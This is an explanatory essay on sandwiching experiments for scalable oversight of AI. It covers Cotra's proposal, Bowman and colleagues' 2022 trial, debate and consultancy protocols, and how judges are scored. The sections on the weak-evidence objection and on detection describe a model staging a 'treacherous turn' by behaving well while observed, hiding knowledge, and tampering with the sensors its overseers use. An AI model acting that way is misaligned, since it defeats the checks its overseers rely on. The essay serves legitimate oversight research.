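# Sandwiching experiments as infrastructure and as early detectors of oversight failure

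## What a sandwiching experiment is and what it leaves unproved

A sandwiching experiment tests whether people who lack the expertise to do a task themselves can get reliable work from an artificial intelligence (AI) system that knows more about the task than they do. Researchers then use experts or an answer key to measure how well these people supervised the system. The system is "sandwiched" because its ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

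Sandwiching experiments belong to research on scalable oversight, which means supervising an AI system on tasks where it knows more or can do more than its supervisors. Developers steer most language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. RLHF works only as long as the raters can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good, and scalable oversight would have to keep working when they no longer can.

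Some researchers consider success in a sandwiching experiment weak evidence, because no human will be able to check the systems that matter most. Others think the experiments are still worth running, because they produce usable methods and expose failures while mistakes still do little harm.

### Three parties and two loops

The design comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), though *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell had anticipated it in 2019. Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and it seemed to her capable of giving better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But when asked a medical question, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might. The problem was how people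 who understand less about illness than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know when they had.

She suggested bringing in a second group who understand more than the model, and seeing whether the first group could be helped to match their judgments. For example, people who cannot code might supervise a coding model, with software engineers as the standard. People who know only one of two languages and have a dictionary for the other might supervise a translation model, with bilingual speakers as the standard.

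Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a procedure and tried it out. Their version has three parties:

- The non-experts understand what the task is and want it done well, but they lack some skill or knowledge without which they can neither do it nor check the model's work.
- The model has most or all of the knowledge it needs and does not reliably apply it.
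- The experts can do the task and judge the result, and they stay out of the experiment until the end.

Until then, the non-experts may not use any help from experts, including anything experts have written. In the medical example, they may not ask a doctor or open a textbook.

Bowman and colleagues use "misaligned" in a specific and fairly mild sense. They count a model as capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as further training on a small set of good examples, would make it perform well. They count it as misaligned if it is capable in that sense but still performs poorly when someone simply asks it to do the task. This definition covers both a model that imitates careless internet users and one that hides what it knows, and much of the later disagreement depends on the difference between the two.

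The experiment has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts repeatedly try to get good behaviour out of the model. With health advice, they might ask the same question in many different wordings and accept only advice that the model gives consistently and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence. They stop when they are convinced that the advice is sound. In the outer loop, the clinicians read the model's output and compare it with what the same model produces under their own careful supervision.

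In the outer loop, researchers use the experts' verdict to revise the oversight method, then send non-experts through the inner loop again. They finish by judging whether any method of that type is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often it fails and how harmful the failures are likely to be. The eventual aim is to do without the outer loop. Non-experts should be able to get the right result in one pass through the inner loop without anyone checking it, because nobody could check it if the system outperformed every expert.

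The basic design has changed little since. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to users who want a model to write a software requirements document but lack the expertise to check the draft. It still measures success by how close non-expert supervision comes to expert supervision.

### The trial of 2022

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, simplified the design for their own trial. They let participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and used existing answer keys in place of the experts. The model was an Anthropic chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

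The experiment used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice exam questions, from high-school level to professional subjects such as law. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on texts of about 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants got five minutes, so they had to rely on the assistant to find the relevant passages.

The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited ten people, five for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant's help and a different 100 without it, and gave a confidence level for every answer. They could restart the conversation if they suspected that the assistant was sticking to an earlier mistake. The researchers excluded one person from each group, leaving four per task, because these two beat the model without help (scoring 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and so didn't count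 as non-experts.

| Accuracy in 2022 | MMLU | Time-limited QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best baseline | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote of four | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

For the best baseline, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and gave the answer from the attempt that a separate scoring model rated highest. The weighted vote counted more confident participants' votes more heavily.

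The gain over the model is more interesting than the gain over the people, because participants who copied the assistant would have scored about the same as it did. Participants gained the extra ten points or so by catching some of the assistant's errors and by working out, as they went along, questioning strategies that drew out knowledge it hadn't shown when asked directly.

The result is more modest when measured against experts, as sandwiching requires. The model's help closed about 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and about 63% on QuALITY. Both fractions are uncertain. The expert figure for MMLU was a guess about how a committee of specialists would do, and with 100 questions per condition, one person's score near 75% has a margin of error of about eight points either way (at 95% confidence). Averaging over four people narrows that margin only somewhat, so the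 ranking of the conditions is more trustworthy than the exact differences between them.

Bowman and colleagues did not claim that plain conversation would be enough to oversee more capable systems, and they explained why. Probably the most serious departure from the design is that participants saw the correct answer after every question, so that they could learn which ways of questioning worked. This does not seem to have inflated the scores much, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But real supervisors don't see the correct answers, and the trial left out a large part of their job, which is deciding when a method is dependable enough to use without them. The instructions for QuALITY also told participants that the assistant alone would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right, which the supervisor of a new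 system could not expect to know.

The researchers thought removing the two high scorers was unavoidable, but it also made cases where the model's help did nothing for people harder to see. Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had in effect been trained for the task, whereas oversight matters most when a model does something unlike its training. Asking a model directly may also bring out only part of its knowledge.

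The assistant also made confident mistakes. One question asked which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White. The correct answer was authoritarian. The participant used three separate conversations and put two of the options to the assistant as true-or-false statements. In one reply the assistant ranked laissez-faire leadership last for output and authoritarian leadership in the middle. In another it called authoritarian leadership the least effective. The assistant contradicted itself, but it rejected the right answer in the same assured tone both times, and the participant chose "democratic".

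Similar mistakes happened on other questions. On MMLU, the model's help raised average confidence from 54% to 80%. The four participants' weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 questions, but it was right on only 81% of those. On QuALITY, where people could search the story for the assistant's quotations and key terms, votes with 99% confidence were right 88% of the time.

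### Debate, consultancy and the information gap

The 2022 assistant made many mistakes, but nobody had set it up to mislead anyone. Many later experiments deliberately include experts who may argue for a false answer. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, must decide which answer is right without knowing what the experts know.

In debate, two experts argue for opposing answers before the judge. Each tries to win, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the protocol in 2018. Its promise depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell, which may not be true.

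In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert, who has no opponent. The experimenters assign the expert the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%. A "dishonest consultant" means only a consultant who was assigned the wrong answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person rates one unreliable source. With human experts as both debaters and consultants, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Consultancy is also closer than debate to everyday use because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer usually has only one model to question.

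Both protocols need a difference in expertise, which researchers often create through an information gap, letting the expert but not the judge read the source text. Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories from QuALITY so that general knowledge would barely help the judge. The debaters had the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, at most about 1.8% of an average story in each round.

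This arrangement is convenient because it works with any expert who can read, human or machine, and the correct answer is known in advance. But the judge's ignorance is unusual because reading the story would end it. A long enough debate would also end it, once the debaters had quoted every line, which is one reason Michael and colleagues penalized judges slightly for each extra round.

### The weak-evidence objection

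The weak-evidence objection is that success in a sandwiching experiment is weak evidence that people could supervise systems no human can check. Someone who raises it can accept every result in the table and still doubt that those results carry over to a more capable system.

One limitation of sandwiching experiments is that they need an answer key. The 75.4% on MMLU is known only because the right answers were already available. Without them, the participants, who were about 80% confident on average, could not have told whether they were scoring 75% or 55%. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes sandwiching as a safer sandbox for learning oversight techniques, but treats it as an open problem when no human can verify a solution or when verifying it costs too much. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from tasks too technical, or spread across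 too many disciplines, for any single person to check in full. It relies on specialists who can each say only that a given option is wrong. Because no expert can fully check the results on such tasks, a method that passed earlier tests has to be taken on trust.

Results from a sandwiching experiment also may not carry over to a gap of a different size or kind. Cotra was fairly hopeful about what happens when models overtake the best humans. If a method had helped less capable people match more capable ones in several domains and at several levels of skill, she saw no particular reason why it should stop working as models went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. That is a reasonable bet for a small step, but a large step changes things that the experiments hold more or less fixed, such as how persuasive the model is and how much of its reasoning a person can follow.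 The inference is shakier still when the experiment relies on an information gap. A judge who has not read a story could follow any argument about it once given the text, whereas a person supervising a system that reasons better than any human might have every document and still be unable to follow its arguments. As recently as October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) described sandwiching as a way to simulate a difference in capability and listed several mechanisms for doing so, each with its own limitations.

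Deception is the hardest part to answer. The 2022 assistant made errors, but it was not trying to mislead anyone. Debate and consultancy come closer to testing deception, since they make an expert argue for a falsehood, but the experimenters decide when that happens and the judge knows the odds. A system that misled people of its own accord might behave well on every question with an answer key and badly on the rest. Cotra discussed the extreme case, a "treacherous turn", in which a model appears helpful during training because it detects that it is in training, then causes harm once training is over. Such a model would do well in a sandwiching experiment whether or not the oversight method worked. She conceded that her proposed projects were not designed to uncover this. She guessed that milder forms of treachery would probably show up first in weaker models, and held that the practical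 know-how from the work would matter even if she was wrong about that.

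## The argument that these experiments are worth running anyway

The weak-evidence objection is about what a success proves. Someone who fully accepts it can still want researchers to run the experiments, because they give people practice at a job that somebody will have to do when the stakes are higher. The experiments also sometimes fail, and a failure may be informative even if a success would not have been.

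Cotra proposed sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, which contains both arguments, mixed with several others. Separating the two is useful because they rest on different premises and most objections apply to only one.

The practice argument has four premises:

1. Oversight of future systems will rely on human judgment, with models helping the people who judge.
2. Its success will depend on low-level details: who judges, what training they get, how researchers put the questions and how they combine the answers.
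3. People learn these details by doing the work.
4. Learning them early helps.

The detection argument has three:

5. Some serious failures of oversight appear first in weaker systems.
6. Experts or an answer key make those failures visible.
7. Researchers then have time to respond.

The practice argument doesn't depend on a protocol that works today continuing to work on systems nobody can check, so the weak-evidence objection barely affects it. The detection argument requires failures, but not successes, to carry over to stronger systems.

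### Learning by doing

The first two premises come from Cotra's passage "Practical know-how and infrastructure". She thought it likely that any successful way of making AI systems do what people want would involve learning from human demonstrations or feedback. She thought it fairly likely that machine-learning tools would also have to extend what people can judge unaided. If so, a lot would depend on mundane details such as which judges researchers pick, how much practice they get, exactly what type of question is used, and how quality is checked. She also mentioned ready-made models that help people judge, and platforms that let a researcher collect good feedback "at the push of a button".

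Her example was a 2020 OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which Christiano led. The team trained a language model to summarize Reddit posts, and its summaries were better than the posters' own. The raters could still evaluate the summaries, so this wasn't yet sandwiching. But the team got better results than the most naive use of ratings would have produced, because it had worked out how to check quality, combine ratings, ask easier versions of the question, and train the raters. It is hard to see how anyone could have learned all that without running the project.

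Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commented on a draft of Cotra's essay in March 2021. His comments cast doubt on premise 1, that oversight will run through human judgment. He would rather have seen researchers find GPT-3's medical knowledge inside the model and get the model to apply it than look for new external pressures to apply to a model treated as a black box. If that approach prevailed, skill in choosing and training judges would matter less. Cotra answered that tools for inspecting a model's internals didn't seem to her to scale to cases where people lack the concepts the model is using, and that there was room for both kinds of work. Premise 1 still seems fairly safe, because it only requires human judgment to be one component of oversight. Someone who could read a model's knowledge directly would still have to judge whether they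 had read it correctly.

If the details mostly concern people, researchers can start learning them before capable models exist. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) made this case for debate. Irving and Askell wanted machine-learning models to be the debaters eventually, but the models of 2019 were too primitive for most interesting tasks. Their plan, quoted by Packt Hub, was to use human debaters instead, learn how best to run debates among people, and apply the lessons once models could take over. Such experiments are social science motivated by machine learning, and they don't require machine-learning expertise. When Irving and Askell announced the work, OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists to do it.

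Another argument for these experiments was that simpler tests might miss problems on the human side. Safety research at the time often used video games, robotics or small grid worlds, where nobody can mislead a judge with rhetoric. Such problems might appear only in more realistic settings, such as a discussion of values in ordinary language. When people play the model's part, judges may respond differently than they would to a real model, but these experiments can still show whether judges can follow a debate at all.

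In the comments on Cotra's essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth raised a more awkward objection to premise 3, that people learn by doing. He pointed out that people have been practising on the sandwiching problem for centuries without getting good at it. For example, a business owner who knows roughly what she wants from a contract, but not the law, relies on a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants. To solve the problem, the two of them would have to write a contract as good as one by a business owner who was also an expert in contract law. Wentworth expected that they usually couldn't. He had seen the same thing with product designers who couldn't code and with people choosing mortgages. On this view, clients and lawyers already provide plenty of evidence that the problem is hard, so one more experiment adds little.

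Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that AI might let a business owner afford help she could never pay for otherwise. She might write an excellent contract if she could first study the relevant law for a year, and perhaps an enormous team of simulated copies of her, each handling a small piece of the problem, could do as well. He presented this as a hope. Models also differ from lawyers in more ordinary ways. A client can't wipe her lawyer's memory and ask again, as participants in the 2022 trial could do with the assistant, or hire an equally good second lawyer for pennies to attack the first one's draft. The history of contracts is therefore a poor guide to how well those methods work.

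Evan Hubinger, then also at MIRI, worried that people would learn the wrong things, because getting GPT-3 to give good medical advice would take a great deal of engineering specific to medicine. He preferred research aimed directly at getting models to report everything they have learned, where researchers could try many techniques quickly. Cotra replied that usefulness was only a check on whether researchers had picked a hard enough task, and that they should skip polishing a product. She also feared that projects about "honesty" would end up correcting errors that people notice easily anyway. Hubinger was more convinced after this, though he still expected a lot of useless product engineering. The 2022 trial avoided most of that engineering by using multiple-choice questions, but this made the task less like real work.

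Another commenter thought Cotra had the order wrong. If it is easier to get from concepts to implementation than the other way round, working on implementation before knowing what to implement wastes time, and the waste is worse if little time remains. How much this matters depends on the kind of implementation work. Software for one debate format may be useless for the next method, but knowing how to pick and train judges should still be useful if the protocol changes.

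### Would the know-how arrive anyway?

Cotra conceded most on premise 4, that learning early helps. She expected that people would eventually develop most of these tools and practices even without a special effort. But she claimed that having them sooner, and having better ones, could still be quite valuable, especially if very capable AI arrives soon and leaves less time for them to develop on their own.

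Cotra listed three benefits. The first was know-how. The second was that people would enter each new stage of AI progress with more helpful assistants for forecasting, policy advice and research. The third was a better chance of discovering or verifying a long-term solution. Hubinger found the first two less convincing because they seemed reasonably likely to happen by default. Cotra replied that the third was pretty likely to happen by default too, and that the value of a push in every case was the speed-up. She guessed that without one, the work would come a couple of years later and there would be less of it.

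In a footnote to the essay, she estimated that long-term solutions accounted for between a third and three quarters of the value. That leaves between a quarter and two thirds for know-how and better assistants together, so the practice argument was only part of her case.

Cotra argued that companies' desire for useful models won't necessarily lead them to do this work, because sandwiching makes a task much harder than it needs to be commercially. A company that wants a good medical model can hire doctors to supervise it, while a sandwiching experiment deliberately avoids using the best available supervisors. Yudkowsky strongly agreed with this part of the draft. Events over the next couple of years fit the argument reasonably well. A commenter who reviewed the essay 20 months after it appeared found little sandwiching work, but a small cottage industry in using RLHF to make models do various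 things. The market was producing general experience with human feedback much faster than experience with judges who know less than the model. Early experience with such judges helps only if later researchers use it.

Early work could also do harm if impressive demonstrations attracted more investment in making AI more powerful. This made Cotra slightly less enthusiastic. She estimated that the world was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, about a hundred times as much as on the kind of alignment work she was proposing. Each extra dollar of alignment work would therefore have to attract about a hundred dollars of other investment to speed up AI as a whole by the same proportion as alignment. Those are 2021 figures, and proportional speed-up may not be the right comparison. Still, a trial in which ten people answer multiple-choice questions was unlikely to cause a surge in investment.

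### Why a failure can count for more than a success

The detection argument depends on an asymmetry that is easiest to see with numbers, which I have assumed because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose there are 200 oversight protocols, half of which would work on a system more capable than every human. That half pass a sandwiching test 95% of the time. The other half pass 70% of the time, because the test is much easier than overseeing such a system.

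| | Pass the test | Fail the test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 protocols that would work | 95 | 5 |
| 100 protocols that would not work | 70 | 30 |
| Share that would work | 58% | 14% |

Of the 165 protocols that pass, 95 would work, so a pass raises the probability that a protocol works from 50% to about 58%. Of the 35 that fail, only 5 would work, so a failure lowers it to about 14%. A pass multiplies the odds by 95/70, or about 1.4, while a failure multiplies them by 5/30, or one sixth. Someone can therefore consistently treat a success in these experiments as weak evidence and a failure as strong evidence.

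In the same table, the test misses 70 of the 100 protocols that wouldn't work, which limits the argument. The starting probability matters as well. Yudkowsky remarked that 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning don't work especially well. If oversight protocols are no better, a pass raises the probability that a protocol works from 5% to just under 7%.

Much also depends on the 95%. Suppose that the experiment is crude, with untrained judges and a confusing interface, so that poor implementation causes most of the failures. A protocol that would work at superhuman level now passes 60% of the time, and one that wouldn't passes 50% of the time. Of the 200 protocols, 90 fail, including 40 that would have worked. A failure now lowers the probability that a protocol would work only from 50% to about 44%, and researchers who abandoned every protocol that failed would throw away a lot of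 good ones.

Weak models can have the same effect, because a debate protocol that fails with poor debaters may work with good ones. Cotra warned in 2021 that models might not yet be powerful enough to help human evaluators much or to take part in debates.

The practice argument also supports the detection argument. With better judges and software, more of the protocols that deserve to pass will pass, which makes the remaining failures more informative.

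Repeated attempts weaken the evidence from a pass. Yudkowsky saw sandwiching as a possible check on whether a method had succeeded, so long as researchers didn't try too many times or use too capable a system. In the earlier example, a protocol that would work passes 95% of the time and one that wouldn't passes 70% of the time. If researchers test each protocol up to three times, making only superficial changes, and count any pass as a success, a protocol that wouldn't work passes about 97% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. A pass then raises the probability that the protocol works only from 50% to 51%. The outer loop's repeated revisions are good practice for the researchers, but they weaken the final result as a test unless they fix the real fault and the team keeps some fresh questions for the end.

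### Which failures appear early

Premise 5 is that some serious failures appear first in weaker systems. Cotra guessed that milder treachery would come first. She suggested that as researchers learned more about how neural networks generalize, they might be able to seek out tasks where this "mini-treachery" was especially likely and study it there. Even if the methods they developed failed against the full version, theorists could learn from the work what they needed to solve.

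She also thought that a significant fraction of the risk came from more mundane failures and unforced errors, which don't require a model to hide anything. In the summarization project, for example, the team trained a second model to predict the raters' preferences. When they optimized the summaries too hard for that model's predictions, the summaries became repetitive and offensive. The team addressed this by adding a penalty for straying too far from human-written summaries. This is a small example, but premise 5 is most plausible for failures of this kind, where the fault is in the training signal and a fairly weak model is enough to expose it.

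Yudkowsky worried about what changes above some threshold of ability. He asked whether the AI in a successful experiment had been too weak to model human psychology in detail, and whether the researchers had applied only a small amount of optimization. He also asked whether the environment, which a much more capable system might change, had stayed the same between training and testing. He wanted researchers to list the conditions during the experiment that its success might have depended on, but he didn't call the experiments useless.

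Those questions mainly restate the weak-evidence objection in more detail, but they also limit the detection argument, because a failure that begins only above the threshold gives no early sign. Premise 5 is only that some failures appear early, so it still holds, but the failures it leaves out include those that worry Yudkowsky most.

### Who would notice

Premise 6 is that experts or an answer key make the failures visible. This matters because Wentworth's main concern about Cotra's proposal was a system whose output looks good to human supervisors without being good. He thought this was by far the most likely failure, leaving aside models that develop their own goals. Human feedback rewards such output, so he considered any project that measured its success entirely by human feedback doomed. He thought such projects might also be harmful, because they would produce the most impressive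 demonstrations.

Wentworth found sandwiching the most promising part of the essay because the experts can see that a result is wrong even when the non-experts are pleased with it. He put the probability at 80% that, without major conceptual progress, nobody could solve the sandwiching problem in a way that carries over between domains. He still expected the attempts to be valuable because they might fail in ways that led to some of that progress, which is close to the detection argument.

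He also predicted that many readers would overlook the rule that excludes experts, even though that rule is what makes the problem interesting. Cotra agreed and said she should have emphasized the rule more. She thought people hadn't worked on the problem enough to know whether it was pretty easy or very hard.

Some questions have no experts in the required sense. One commenter observed that experts give conflicting moral advice. If the non-experts mostly oppose abortion and the experts mostly support it, neither group is making a mistake that the other can correct, so matching the experts is the wrong goal. Wentworth replied that such disagreements matter little for catastrophic risk, because an AI system that got stuck on them would already share nearly all the values that people take for granted. He may be right about the risk, but sandwiching experiments could still miss some oversight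 failures. Irving and Askell expected that some problems with human judges might appear only in discussions of value-laden questions, which often have no answer key.

There are also no experts to consult once a model outperforms everyone. Cotra's essay ends with some tentative ideas for that situation, using a model that picks stocks better than any analyst:

- Researchers could train one version of the model with feedback from professional analysts and another with feedback from ordinary people, giving both groups the best available assistance. If the assistance works, the two versions should behave alike.
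- They could compare the model with one trained on what prices actually did over the following year.
- They could inspect the model's internals, after first testing their tools on a system such as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that plays better than any human, to see whether professional players learn anything new from it.

None of these is as good as an expert with the right answer. Two groups that agree may share the same mistake, and the inspection tools would need to exist first. Cotra herself was wary of relying on later outcomes, because a sufficiently capable system could tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure those outcomes.

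### Time to respond

Premise 7 is that seeing a failure early leaves time to respond. Cotra wanted researchers to encounter serious problems while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe and there was time to study the problems properly, instead of rushing out fixes under pressure from competitors. Bowman and colleagues' procedure allows this because the experts can find a fault before anyone has to depend on the method.

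Yudkowsky doubted that people would use the time a warning gave them. Discussing tools that might reveal what a model is thinking, he imagined them providing a couple of warning lights before people went ahead anyway and died, perhaps because of an arms race. Hubinger thought that once a model is actively trying to trick such tools, "we've already lost", so the tools are useful mainly for avoiding that situation. Both points apply to warnings from sandwiching experiments. A warning helps only if it is accurate, comes early enough, and reaches people who are willing to slow down, and an experiment can do nothing about whether people are willing.

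Even so, the critics didn't want the work to stop. Yudkowsky said that if he saw a proposal as good as the summarization project going unfunded, he would start writing to other funders, or possibly have MIRI pay for it. In 2022, Cotra published an essay on how fairly naive safety methods could end in an AI takeover. When a reader asked whether she had changed her mind about sandwiching, she answered that she was "still fairly optimistic" about it. She had deliberately assumed naive methods in the essay, but she thought that carefully constructed versions of debate and similar protocols could make a significant difference, and that researchers could test them by sandwiching.

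## Protocols, measures and software the experiments produced

If the practice argument is right, sandwiching experiments should produce things that later researchers use, and researchers have reused a good deal. But reuse alone is weak evidence for the argument, because people also reuse a dataset or baseline just because it is available and lets them compare their results with earlier ones. Reuse is stronger evidence when a team avoids a known mistake or answers a new question because of what an earlier team learned.

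### Two debates that didn't help

Much of the later work on debate started from two experiments in which debate failed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people answer questions about a long story better after reading one argument for each of two answers. They hired 14 experienced freelance writers, who read stories from QuALITY and defended assigned answers, some right and some wrong. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

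The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with the full story. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers. On these, judges who saw only the story were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who also saw the quotations and 71.7% for those who saw both the quotations and the arguments. Adding the arguments therefore didn't improve accuracy further. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

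One possible reason was that the two arguments were independent, so neither included a rebuttal of the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round of counter-arguments. They kept the better 16 of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges could also abstain, and the payment scheme at first made this worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure. The team raised the threshold to 75% because the judges were more confident than expected.

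| After the counter-arguments | Quotations only | Quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 60% threshold: right | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| 60% threshold: wrong | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 60% threshold: abstained | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% threshold: right | 66.7% | 64.7% |
| 75% threshold: wrong | 13.7% | 13.3% |
| 75% threshold: abstained | 19.6% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference. With only 16 judges, the experiment could have missed a benefit of a few points, but there is no sign of one in the results.

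Michael and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the earlier one, changed several things at once. They hid the story from the judge, gave the judge unlimited time, and let the judge question the debaters. They also removed the limit on the number of rounds, so a debater always had to allow for another reply. They suspected that judges in the earlier experiments had learned about as much from skimming the story as they could have from the arguments. Debate beat consultancy under the new protocol.

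Because everything changed together, we can't tell from that result which change mattered, but later experiments give some hints. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters and found that human judges were equally accurate whether they could ask questions or just read a finished transcript. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also found no difference between one-turn and two-turn debates. This leaves the hidden story as the most likely explanation, although the 2023 experiment also used skilled human debaters, most of them from a university debate team.

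If that is right, the change that made debate work may also have made the test easier to pass. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. They take this as a sign that some of the gain comes from debaters finding evidence rather than from judges getting better at checking claims. The benefit of quotations in the first Parrish experiment fits this explanation. But human consultants revealed more of the story than debates did (5.8% on average, against 3.5%), so the amount of evidence can't explain debate's lead over consultancy. An opponent helps mainly by quoting what the other side would leave out.

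### One round of a debate

In the protocol of Michael and colleagues, the judge starts a debate by reading the question and the two possible answers and stating a probability for each, usually close to 50%. The two debaters then write their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's.

Each speech can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. Software marks the quotations so that the judge knows they are word for word. The judge sees neither speech until both debaters have submitted theirs. Otherwise the judge could guess who was lying from how long each debater took, since the one defending the wrong answer often needed longer.

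The judge then replies, also in up to 750 characters. The judge might ask a question, explain how they currently read the evidence, or demand that one debater prove a particular point. The judge also updates the two probabilities, which the debaters can see, and decides whether to continue. If the debate continues, the debaters now speak one after the other. When the judge stops, the current probabilities become the verdict, and all three participants learn the right answer and fill in a feedback form.

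The team settled most of these details through pilots. They made the openings simultaneous because a first speaker could frame the whole debate, and a dishonest debater who spoke second could fit an account around the honest debater's case. They made later speeches sequential because that made the argument easier to follow. They had also tried leaving the judge out until the end, but the debaters kept repeating the same points and left judges' basic confusions unaddressed. Honest debaters often stopped too soon because they overestimated how clear their case was to someone who hadn't read the story.

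Cotra expected people to gain this kind of knowledge only by running experiments. But some of it may be specific to human debaters. Letting the judge interrupt solved a problem in the pilots, yet it made no difference to accuracy when Khan and colleagues used models as debaters and fixed the number of rounds in advance.

### Scoring the judge

Michael and colleagues scored each judge with the formula

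score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gives to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is zero. A judge who gives the right answer 80% after two continuations scores −0.32 − 0.10, or about −0.42. A third continuation improves on that only if it raises the probability above about 0.83.

The logarithm rewards honest reporting. Suppose a judge is 80% sure. Reporting 80% gives an expected score of about −0.72 before the penalty. Reporting 99% gives about −1.34, because the judge is wrong one time in five and each of those errors lowers the score so much. The penalty is meant to keep debates short. The team chose 0.05 so that a judge who was 90% confident would still gain from another round that raised this to 92%. The debaters' scores had no such penalty, because it could have let a debater who expected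 to lose gain by losing quickly.

Someone who says 50% at the start and leaves scores −1. Human debates averaged slightly better, at −0.89. The average was worse than −1 in human consultancies (−1.24), in debates with GPT-4 as the debaters (−1.20) and in consultancies with GPT-4 as the consultant (−1.16).

The score for human consultancy is surprisingly low, given that judges got 74% of those questions right. A judge who was right that often and always reported 74% confidence would have scored about −0.83 before the penalty. Consultancies lasted four rounds on average, so the penalty can account for only about 0.20 of the shortfall. The remaining 0.20 or so came from misplaced confidence. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this, and it matters for oversight because a supervisor who is confidently wrong has no reason to recheck the answer.

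The penalty didn't work entirely as planned. Judges often ended debates too early, and the researchers thought they might have failed to account for the effort of judging another round. Khan and colleagues knew of this problem and fixed their debates at three rounds, partly to avoid it. This small change is a clear case of one team's experience improving another's design.

### Persuasiveness and the gap to experts

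Khan and colleagues wanted a measure that, unlike a judge's score, didn't require an answer key. They started from the win rate, which is how often a judge picks a given debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so they had each pair of debaters swap sides and averaged the results.

They then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system chess players use. If debaters A and B have ratings E_A and E_B, the formula predicts that A wins with probability

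1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of the time, and one rated 200 points above should win about 76%. The team rated 20 debaters on this scale, built from four language models with various methods of selecting or improving their arguments. Each debater played only four matches, because the tournament paired opponents so that a few matches were enough to rank them.

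The ratings measure persuasiveness, which may have little to do with truth. GPT-4-Turbo, the main model judge, preferred longer arguments, so the team imposed strict word limits. Otherwise a debater could raise its rating just by writing more. A more basic limitation is that showing that persuasive debaters lead judges to the truth still requires an answer key. On QuALITY, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. A developer can compute the rating on questions nobody can answer, but has to assume that the relationship found on science-fiction stories also holds for those questions.

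The other measure, performance gap recovered, compares a protocol with the best and worst cases:

(protocol accuracy − naive accuracy) / (expert accuracy − naive accuracy)

The naive judge sees only the question and the possible answers, while the expert judge can also read the story. Among model judges, the naive judge was right 48% of the time, the judge of a debate 75.6%, and the expert 92.5%. Debate recovered 27.6 of the 44.5 points between the naive and expert judges, or 62% of the gap. Consultancy, with 54% accuracy, recovered about 13% of it.

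This is the same calculation that gave 55% and 63% for the 2022 trial. It suits sandwiching because it measures success against the experts, but the result depends on how accurate the expert figure is. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges had a naive accuracy of 60% and an accuracy of 88% with debate. Khan and colleagues didn't test human experts, so they used a published figure of 89%, which they considered a lower bound. With that figure, debate recovers 97% of the gap, but if experts could answer every question correctly, it recovers only 70%. The measure's name and recent popularity didn't come from sandwiching experiments either. Khan and colleagues took it from a 2023 paper by Collin Burns and others on training strong models with labels from weaker ones.

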